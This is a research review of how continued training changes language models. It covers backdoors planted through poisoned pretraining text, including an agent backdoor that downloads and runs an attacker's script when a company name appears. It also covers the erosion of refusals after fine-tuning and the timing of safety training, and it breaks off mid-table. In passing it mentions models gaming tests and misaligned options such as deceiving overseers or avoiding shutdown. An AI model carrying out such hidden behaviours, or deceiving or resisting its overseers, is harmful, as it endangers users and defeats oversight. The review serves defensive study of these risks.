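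Experiments with other models show that continued pretraining can shift political slant. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) further pretrained two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan news and social media. Their slant generally moved toward that of the new text, but mostly by small amounts. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on news scripted by the Chinese government, then gave it ordinary English post-training. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had made no difference.

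These two results don't necessarily conflict. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, and Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese text that could outweigh the new articles. Waight and colleagues also trained the model on random Chinese web pages, which made it more favourable to the government too, though less so. In the web collection they used, 1.64% of Chinese documents closely matched state-scripted or state-curated news. The share reached 24% among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions. A company that continues training a Western model on ordinary Chinese web text could therefore give it a slant that the old model did not have.

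## Do hidden backdoors survive further training?

Backdoors can survive further training, but how well they last depends on the kind of training. Some backdoors that researchers planted during pretraining were almost as strong after ordinary post-training. Continued pretraining on clean (unpoisoned) text weakens them slowly, though the longest run described below used only about 6 billion tokens.

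### How poisoned text creates a backdoor

An attacker with no access to the developer's systems can plant a backdoor by publishing text that the developer later collects as training data. Each poisoned document contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and pairs it with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns this link as it would any other pattern in the text. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the link.

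Getting such text into a training set seems feasible. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which would be up to 0.27% of OLMo's pretraining data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, identify public discussion pages as a much broader route and introduce a way to estimate how much malicious text remains after web crawling and filtering.

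Ordinary tests can't reveal a backdoor unless a prompt happens to contain the trigger. Testers can't realistically find the trigger by guessing, since a phrase of three tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has about 2×10¹⁵ possible forms. Zhang and colleagues found that models with a backdoor for producing gibberish were indistinguishable from clean ones when the trigger was absent.

### How much poison does it take?

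Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In most experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. Poisoning 0.001%, or about a million tokens, was enough for the simplest behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whether the training set is large or small. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 none did. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would have taken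 about 600 times as much text.

A clean base model can still acquire a backdoor during continued pretraining if the new data are poisoned. Souly and colleagues took three checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end. They trained each on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. With the same learning rate, all three learned the behaviour after about the same amount of poisoned text.

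Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more poison.

### What survives post-training

After pretraining, Zhang and colleagues turned their models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data, including examples of safe answers. They had planted four behaviours, each in separate models, at the 0.1% rate:

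| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating confidential instructions | Yes | Above one billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a chosen product or false claim | No | Favoured it more often than clean models did |

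The last of these isn't strictly a backdoor, because it affects everyone who asks about the subject.

The third attack's failure is encouraging, but it has two possible explanations. Safety training may have overwritten the backdoor, or models trained on only 100 billion tokens may never have learned to give coherent harmful answers. The poisoned models often produced broken text when the trigger was present, so the poison still had some effect. Souly and colleagues also point to earlier work on "sleeper agents", in which backdoors fine-tuned into larger models survived safety training.

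Post-training seems to work best when it directly opposes the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. This was a favourable test because they knew which behaviour to train against, whereas a developer who inherits an unknown backdoor would not.

Clean post-training did much less against a backdoor in an agent that writes commands for a user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The hidden behaviour was to download and run an attacker's script. In the most successful version, the trigger was a company's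 name in a file path, which a user could mention innocently. The table gives the share of such requests for which at least one of 32 attempts included the malicious command, averaged over three training runs:

| Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
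| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the jump after supervised fine-tuning to the chat format. A base model has not learned to answer requests in that format, so the backdoor usually doesn't appear until fine-tuning teaches the model to do so. The largest model averaged 30.2%, but its runs ranged from 1.3% to 85%, so the backdoor can sometimes appear before fine-tuning. Still, as with cognitive biases, finding no backdoor in the base model is weak evidence that the finished agent has none.

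Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single request. On one attempt, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command 51% of the time. Another version, triggered by a rare string of characters, succeeded on only 10.5% of requests even with 32 attempts. When the team cut that version's poison to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rate in a single run was 1.4%.

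Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On five standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On a separate set of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in 0.0% of attempts.

Commercial post-training is much longer than the supervised fine-tuning tested here, which used at most about 3 billion tokens, counting repeats. All of Olmo 3 7B's post-training, by comparison, used 45 billion. Longer post-training might weaken the backdoor further. But the attack also became more successful as the models grew, and the largest was still far smaller than commercial models.

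### How quickly clean pretraining weakens a backdoor

A backdoor that survives post-training may not survive continued pretraining, which uses far more text, though little of that text may bear on the hidden behaviour. Hu and colleagues did not even test a mid-training stage, and they describe its effect on poison as unknown.

The best evidence comes from Souly and colleagues' work with Pythia. They resumed pretraining from the halfway checkpoint and added poisoned text until the trigger almost always made the model switch to German. They then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, or 3.6 billion tokens, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. The longest comparison they describe reached 3,000 steps, or 6.3 billion tokens.

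The backdoor weakened slowly in all three versions tested. The versions differed in how the poisoned data was distributed, which affected the rate of decline in a way that is hard to predict. In one version, the backdoor faded faster than in another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

In another test, the team poisoned the model with five batches shortly before the end of pretraining, then completed the last 995 steps, about 2.1 billion tokens, on clean text. The success rate fell roughly logarithmically, which means that each doubling of clean training removed about the same number of percentage points, and a decline like this is quick at first and then very slow. If each doubling removed five points (an invented figure), going from 6.3 billion to 200 billion clean tokens, or five doublings, would remove only another 25 points. Nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

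Clean training also made the backdoor harder to find by trying phrases similar to the trigger. Just after poisoning, such phrases sometimes set off the backdoor. This soon became rare during clean training, though the real trigger still worked some of the time. Benchmark scores didn't reveal the backdoor either, since the model stayed within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

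Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested a much shorter clean run. They planted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B through continued pretraining, then trained the model on clean web text for 20 steps, about 84 million tokens. The backdoors worked as well as before.

Backdoors planted during fine-tuning may be easier to remove than those planted during pretraining. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano model to insert an attacker's encryption key into the code it wrote. After further fine-tuning on clean coding examples, the model reproduced no part of the key. Souly and colleagues found that 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated a backdoor they had fine-tuned into Llama 3.1 8B. But Lin and colleagues trained only a small set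 of added weights, and their backdoor required an exact copy of the key, which is easy to disrupt. Neither result shows that clean text would remove a backdoor planted during pretraining.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers, each written in reply to a user called Michael. A copy of the same model wrote the lists under instructions to answer in German, though they contained no German words. A model can sometimes pick up a trait from such data if it shares its starting weights with the model that wrote it.

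The model never answered in German when trained on these poisoned lists alone. When the team added 100,000 similar lists for other users, without the German instruction, the model answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German and none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect.

In a second experiment, which is closer to a safety problem, the poisoned examples showed the model gaming a test under instructions that asked it to. After fine-tuning on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under the same instructions were misaligned, up from 4.3% before. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the share rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary assistant prompt the share was 4.5%, so a test without the special instructions would have missed the change.

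Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples help by providing a contrast. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the model may associate the hidden trait with the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger or the trait, leave the trigger as the better predictor. Their simplified model gives the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

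L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for closely matched clean data. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

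The experiments are broadly consistent with this. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German answers. In the second experiment, mathematics problems left misalignment at 6.0%, but general instructions raised it to 9.7%.

Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples together instead of adding the clean ones afterwards, and they did not test pretraining, so their results don't show that continued pretraining on clean text strengthens an inherited backdoor. The more immediate problem is screening new data. A developer might train a small model on one dataset, find nothing wrong, and then accidentally create a backdoor by combining that dataset with similar data from another source.

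### Building on someone else's base model

A developer who continues training another organisation's model should assume that any backdoor in it is still there. The clean runs that researchers have tested are short compared with a large commercial run such as Thomson's:

| Continued training | Clean tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Bouger and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 84 million | 0.01 |
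| Souly and colleagues, poisoned near the end | 2.1 billion | 0.3 |
| Souly and colleagues, poisoned halfway | 3.6 to 6.3 billion | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Thomson, not tested for backdoors | 200 billion in total | 0.5 |

Thomson's run used about 30 times as many tokens as the longest backdoor test, but no more tokens per parameter. Nobody has established which measure better predicts how far a backdoor fades. Souly and colleagues also stayed close to Pythia's original training conditions, whereas continued pretraining usually uses new data and often re-warms the learning rate. The extra forgetting from these changes might erase backdoors faster, but replaying old data, using a low learning rate or averaging the new weights with the old ones might help preserve them.

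Training aimed at backdoors looks more promising than adding clean text. Bouger and colleagues taught models to ignore one known trigger by showing it in otherwise ordinary documents. After 20 training steps, this often disabled other backdoors too. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger for German also stopped the one for French. The same effect appeared in the *Gaperon* (2025) models, whose developers had planted harmless language-switching triggers throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and remove it, in the hope of disabling any unknown ones.

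That method is still far from guaranteed to work. Bouger and colleagues planted only triggers made of three uncommon words, so the models may simply have learned to ignore such phrases. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence also mostly survived when other types were removed.

Training from scratch avoids inherited backdoors, but a few hundred bad documents in the huge amount of text the developer must collect may be enough to create a new backdoor. A developer who starts from an existing model relies on someone else's filtering and any available records of the model's lineage, and takes a similar risk with the text they add. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting permissions and checking commands before they run, which can stop a malicious command even if nobody knows the trigger. These precautions protect less against a backdoor that changes only what the model writes.

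## What happens to refusals when a model is trained further?

An assistant model often refuses fewer harmful requests after further training, even when the new data are harmless. The loss ranges from almost none to most of the model's refusals, depending on the data, the model and its earlier safety training. Nearly all the measurements come from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, whereas continued pretraining uses billions of tokens of ordinary text, so we can't use them to predict how many refusals a large run would remove. A base model has no trained refusals to lose, so a developer who continues pretraining one needs to know whether the usual safety training still works afterwards. There is much less evidence about that.

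### Harmless data, harmful answers

The finding goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. It leaves out partly harmful answers, so it isn't simply the opposite of the refusal rate. They then trained two assistants for one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers:

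| Assistant | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but extra passes through the data did not always. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected, which an average over all categories would hide. Training on deliberately harmful data did far more damage, with just ten examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

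The subject of the new data also matters. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on school mathematics, Python code or the sentiment of film reviews, with 5,000 to 10,000 examples of each. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer, was 66.0% after mathematics, 46.4% after code and 6.2% after sentiment. The two high figures may overstate the risk to a commercial assistant, because the team started with the base model and did the safety training themselves, using 10,000 examples. Meta's safety training of Llama 2 Chat was much more extensive.

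### Several subjects in a row

A company may adapt the same model more than once. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples for each of the first three and similar amounts for the others. Its safety score fell every time:

| Start | After medicine | After law | After code | After finance | After science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
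| 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |

The order of the first three subjects made little difference, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9 for all six possible orders. Mistral 7B Instruct's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 after the same three subjects. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped only from 46.1 to 44.8, so MMLU would have shown little sign of the larger decline.

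The safety score averages the share of harmful requests refused, a truthfulness score and a score for freedom from social bias. It fell by 48 points after three subjects. Even a drop in refusals from 100% to zero would account for only 33 of those points, so truthfulness or bias must also have become much worse. The starting score is surprisingly high, since a seven-billion-parameter model released in 2023 would need a truthfulness score of at least 74% to reach it. The repeated decline is therefore more convincing than the exact numbers. It doesn't prove that changing subjects does extra harm, because the total amount of training grew with each subject. Training for equally long on medicine alone would separate the two effects.

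### Why the loss can be sudden

In a model with billions of weights, a step that improves mathematics would seem unlikely to disturb the few directions that control refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a mathematical argument for why it can. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each change of weights affects the model's answers to safety prompts. F is very large in a few directions and close to zero in most others. Training on mathematics may at first move the weights almost at right angles to the sensitive directions. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and this can bend the path towards those directions. The distance moved along them then grows with the square of training time t, and the loss grows with the square of that distance:

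safety loss ≥ a constant × γ² t⁴

Here γ measures how strongly the path bends. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16, so the damage is hard to see at first and then grows quickly. If the new task moves the weights in a sensitive direction from the start, the loss grows with t² instead.

Springer, Lee and colleagues call the loss inevitable, but their proof covers only the early part of training and applies only if the path bends in this way. Their experiments confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions but did not test the fourth-power law. The results also differed greatly between models. After full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems, Qwen3 1.7B's average harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 on the five-point scale, while Llama 3.2 3B's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. When the team trained only a small set of added weights on mathematics or conversation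 summaries, the Llama model's score did not rise.

The team also calculated how far each weight change extended into the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, this score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but it failed when the team trained only added weights. The calculation requires the finished weight change, so a developer would need at least a trial run to get a warning.

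Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, observed a sudden loss of safety. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved towards those of a copy trained on harmful answers. The weights moved quickly at first, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, but the score dropped sharply to below 1. This looks more like crossing the edge of a safe region than the accelerating movement in the geometric argument. Either way, a good safety score partway through a run is weak evidence that the model will still be safe at the end.

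### Elasticity

Another explanation starts from the amounts of data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model drifts back towards the distribution that dominated its training, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a data compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Suppose a model learns from a large pretraining set D₁, a small safety set D₂ and a still smaller new set D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both of the older sets less well, and up to a constant factor

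rate of loss on D₂ = k × rate of loss on D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

The model therefore loses its fit to the smaller set faster. For Olmo 3 7B, k would be about 130 if all of its post-training data counted as the safety set. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, in which the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem applies only when D₃ is much smaller than D₂. Continued pretraining can easily break that condition, since Thomson used 200 billion tokens, more than four times as many as Olmo 3's entire post-training. The theorem also treats the model as having learned all three sets together, so it leaves out the order of training and the learning rate, both of which affect forgetting. For a long run on new text, the same reasoning would suggest that the model drifts towards the new text as well as the old.

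Ji and colleagues tested the idea by saving successive checkpoints of Llama models during fine-tuning. They then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. But the two directions used different answers as training text, and one set may have been easier to predict.

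In the other test, they trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers lost their safety faster at first, before the decline levelled off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining. This supports the idea that safety training can be shallow. It doesn't show that harmless text has the same effect, because unsafe answers directly train a model not to refuse.

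*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Two assistants were fine-tuned on 3,000 Dolly examples, chosen by the size of the gradient each produced. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, 12.7% with random examples and 5.8% with mid-sized gradients. The examples with large gradients also left the model's predictions closer to those of its pretrained base and further from those of the original assistant.

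That fits elasticity, but the large gradients came mostly from questions paired with very short answers, where an assistant would normally answer at length, so the change of format may explain part of the damage. Sentiment training seems to be a counterexample, because its answers are one-word labels and its effect was mild. But a model trained only on such labels might answer a harmful request with a label too, which a judge would count as safe.

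### Safety scores after large-scale training

Continued pretraining involves far more text than any of these experiments, but the text is usually ordinary prose or code rather than answers in a chat. It could erode refusals more because the run is longer, or less because nothing in the text teaches the model to comply with requests. The published scores aren't enough to tell which. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites earlier work as evidence of safety losses in models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law, but gives no scores.

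The clearest figures are for Cisco's Foundation-Sec models, which descend from Llama 3.1 8B through continued pretraining on security text and new post-training. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares them with Meta's own assistant on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests:

| Model | HarmBench pass rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.75% |
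| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, with system prompt | 95.00% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, with system prompt | 93.00% |
| Same, with a separate safety filter | 98.25% |

Foundation-Sec's higher scores don't show that security text made Llama safer. The system prompt, instructions that the model reads before each conversation, guided the security models towards safe answers, and their post-training also differed from Meta's. A model built this way can pass most of HarmBench with only basic instruction tuning and a suitable prompt, but anyone who runs the weights can remove that protection by leaving the prompt out.

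A fair test of the base-model route would give the same post-training to the original and extended base models:

loss due to continued pretraining = R(original base + recipe) − R(extended base + recipe)

where R is the refusal rate with the same system prompt. For Foundation-Sec, this would require putting Llama's original base model through Cisco's post-training. The result from Ji and colleagues that safety wore off faster after more pretraining is a reason to run the test, although their extra pretraining used no new specialist subject.

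Thomson is the closest example for a finished assistant. The final model scored only 2.5 points below Qwen 3.5 on adversarial testing, but its later preference training and reinforcement learning may have repaired damage from the legal text, so the small difference doesn't show that continued pretraining did little harm.

The closest result for training on a new language is that some Japanese versions of Qwen refuse fewer politically sensitive questions. The original refusals mostly reflected censorship, so their decline is weak evidence about whether the models still refuse to help with a crime.

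### Remedies and their costs

Alssum and colleagues compared several ways of protecting refusals during fine-tuning:

| Method | Attack success after mathematics | Mathematics solved | Attack success after code | Code tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Replay with recorded outputs (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Removing conflicting gradients (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
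| Penalty on changes to important weights (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Penalty on changes to internal activity (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Merging weight changes (MagMax) | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

Small differences in ability mean little here. The code test has 164 problems, so 20.7% and 18.9% are only three problems apart.

DER replays a small set of safety examples, equal to 5% of the new data, and penalizes any change in the model's output scores on them. Simpler forms of replay have done less well in other studies. When Qi and colleagues added 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 22.1%, compared with 31.8% without them and 5.5% before training. Adding 250 examples worked just as well. Guo and colleagues mixed 10% safety data into the training data for each subject. After three subjects, the safety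 score had fallen from 91.4 to 64.8 with the safety data and to 43.6 without it.

One likely reason for the difference is that Alssum and colleagues replayed part of the dataset originally used to train the model to refuse. Someone who downloads an assistant doesn't have that dataset, but they can record the assistant's answers to harmful prompts before training and replay those.

These methods may also make the model refuse harmless requests. In runs on mathematics where a tenth of the new data was harmful, DER models refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF models and 1.3% for unprotected models. But LwF failed when a fifth of the data was harmful. Attacks then succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for DER.

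**Constrained updates.** A-GEM compares the gradient of the new task, g, with the gradient on stored safety examples, g_safe. If their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

g ← g − (g · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

The method recalculates the safety gradient as training proceeds. This matters because, according to the geometric argument, directions that are safe at the start may not stay safe. Guo and colleagues found evidence for this with their own method, which keeps updates away from the weight directions most important for safety. Recalculating those directions after each subject gave a safety score of 85.2, versus 80.1 when they stayed fixed. The full method lowered performance on the new subjects by only 1.3 points, and the constraint made each training step take about 18% longer.

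**Adding back the weight difference.** If a developer has both an assistant and its base model, subtracting one set of weights from the other isolates what post-training changed. The developer can then extend the base and add that change:

θ_restored = θ_extended + α (θ_assistant − θ_base)

where α sets how much of the change to add. This needs no new safety data and almost no compute, but all three models must have the same design. Wang and colleagues give the idea some support. They created a similar difference through preference training on safe answers, and adding more of it to the original model made the model steadily safer. They did not add it after a long run on new text, when the other weights may have changed too much for the old difference to fit.

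MagMax, the closest method in the table, combines the changes from safety training and task training by keeping the larger change for each weight. It protected refusals less well than replay, and the resulting model solved fewer code problems.

Bach and colleagues found that a developer can reduce the damage to refusals without any safety data by leaving out training examples with unusually large gradients. After training on four tasks in a row, Qwen3-4B had an attack success rate of 6.0% with this method, compared with 16.6% with ordinary training. Keeping only the examples with the smallest gradients lowered the rate to 3.0% but also lowered task performance by 1.8 points. The method discarded about 80% of each batch, which would be a problem for a company with little specialist text.

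A developer who extends an assistant can also repeat its safety training. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) used preference training in which the preferred answer to a harmful request was always a refusal. With 10,000 examples or more, models began to lose general ability or refuse harmless requests, though the threshold varied between models. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was the safest model but also the most likely to refuse harmless requests. Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct's refusal rate stayed stable even with the largest datasets.

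A full repeat may not always be necessary. Guo and colleagues test the refusal rate after each subject. If it has fallen by more than 5% from its original value, they train for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety and subject data. In their trials, 400 steps recovered only 0.2 points more safety than 200 and reduced performance on the new subject by 0.4 points.

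## Can safety added late match safety built in from the start?

Safety data added late can make a model refuse harmful requests about as well as the same data used from the start. Late data seems to have less effect than early data on which values a model acts on in unfamiliar situations, and it is a poor substitute for never teaching the model dangerous knowledge. The direct comparisons of early and late training all used models with fewer than seven billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the much larger models that companies adapt.

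Adding safety late takes little compute and is easy to revise. One of the studies below used about 20,000 processor-hours for each training run of 550 billion tokens. At that rate, training on another billion tokens of safety text would take about 36 processor-hours. If a company changes its rules, it can repeat a short final stage, but it can't afford to repeat the whole run. Adding safety late is also the only option for someone who downloads a finished model.

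The case for building in safety from the start is that pretraining covers far more situations than post-training and shapes the model's internal representations while they are still forming. Elasticity is another reason, since a model that drifts back towards its pretraining data would do less harm if that data already contained the behaviour the developer wants.

### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

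In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web text, code, mathematics and synthetic text. They used three kinds of safety data: harmful web pages rewritten to keep the facts and explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and harmful pages with a special warning tag inserted at random points. One model began receiving this data at the start of pretraining, another after 20% of it and a third after 60%. A fourth model never received it and trained only on text judged safe.

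Each model also trained only on safe text before its safety data was introduced, so a late start in this study is quite different from inheriting an ordinary base model, which has trained on harmful pages all along. The study tests when to introduce safety data in a carefully filtered run, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer adds that data after ordinary pretraining.

With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. The differences were clearest after the team fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics, when the model that started at 20% was the safest.

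The results changed when the team used SafeBeam, a method that generates several continuations at once and discards those most likely to produce the warning tag next. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% gave the safest model before instruction tuning, after it and after the mathematics training. However, SafeBeam worked better with a start at 20% or 60% against an attack that searches for a string of characters to make the model comply. Under ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference against that attack.

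The first version of the paper, from January 2026, concluded that starting earlier is generally better. The February revision finds no single best time, and under ordinary sampling it often favours starting 20% to 60% of the way through training. For models that someone will fine-tune later, it still recommends starting at 0% or 20%. The evidence favours starting that early for those models, but the choice between 0% and 20% depends on how the model generates its answers.

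Starting early did not make the models refuse too much. Under ordinary sampling, the models that started earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful. Average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning was 37.2% for the model that started at 0%, 36.7% for 20%, 35.6% for 60% and 36.1% for safe text alone. On trivia questions, the model that started at 0% scored 12.7% and the model trained on safe text alone scored 6.0%, perhaps because rewriting a harmful page keeps facts that filtering removes.

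The team also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell safe passages from unsafe ones using only the model's internal activity. The probes separated the two more cleanly in models that had started on safety data earlier, especially if the data included the warning tag. Early safety data therefore changes a model's representations. But training with the tag directly teaches a model to recognize harmful text, so some improvement was to be expected, and the model with the cleanest separation was not the safest under ordinary sampling.

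An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, since the model that started at 0% received it over 600 billion tokens of training and the one that started at 60% over only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this. The amount of safety data can't explain all the results, because the model that started at 20% beat the one that started at 0% on several tests. Still, the study can't measure the effect of timing alone.

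### The same data, early or late

A later experiment fixes that problem. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution for an assistant and had a language model add short first-person comments to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each comment discusses the text so far in light of the constitution. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on exactly the same comments only in the final stage. Both models then had the same post-training.

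The team measured how often each model chose the answer that fits the constitution, and how often it avoided the risky option in moral dilemmas that the training data never targeted. The early model did better on both, and its lead grew in the larger experiment:

| Lead of the early model over the late one | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
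| Moral dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard constitution questions | about 7 points | 14 points |

In the larger experiment, the early model's choices in the dilemmas put truthfulness and justice first. The late model put learning and creativity first, as did the models trained without any comments, so the late comments apparently did little to change its priorities.

The late model, however, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) at least as well as the early one at both sizes. When Minder and colleagues trained the finished assistants on 60,000 examples from chemistry education, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early safety training gave no clear protection. Replaying 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. For preserving refusals, replaying safety data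 during the new training seems to matter much more than how early the model first saw such data.

The early model kept its lead on values after the chemistry training and after the team disabled refusals by removing the internal direction that controls them. This is the best evidence so far that early training can instil something that late training does not. But the advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the answers used in post-training matched the style of the comments, so a company that does its own post-training on such a base could lose it. Another important limit is that the scores come from the probabilities the models assigned to fixed options, not from free answers, in which models this small often hedge or refuse.

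### Text about how AI systems behave

The most prominent evidence that late training is nearly enough comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether a model behaves badly partly because it has read so much about AI systems behaving badly. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. One had ordinary data, and one had data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic stories, news articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in the documents given to one model and badly in those given to the other.

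The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned option and a misaligned one, such as deceiving an overseer or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, but not those in the 1,503 questions drawn from a textbook. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned option this often:

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
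|---|---|---|
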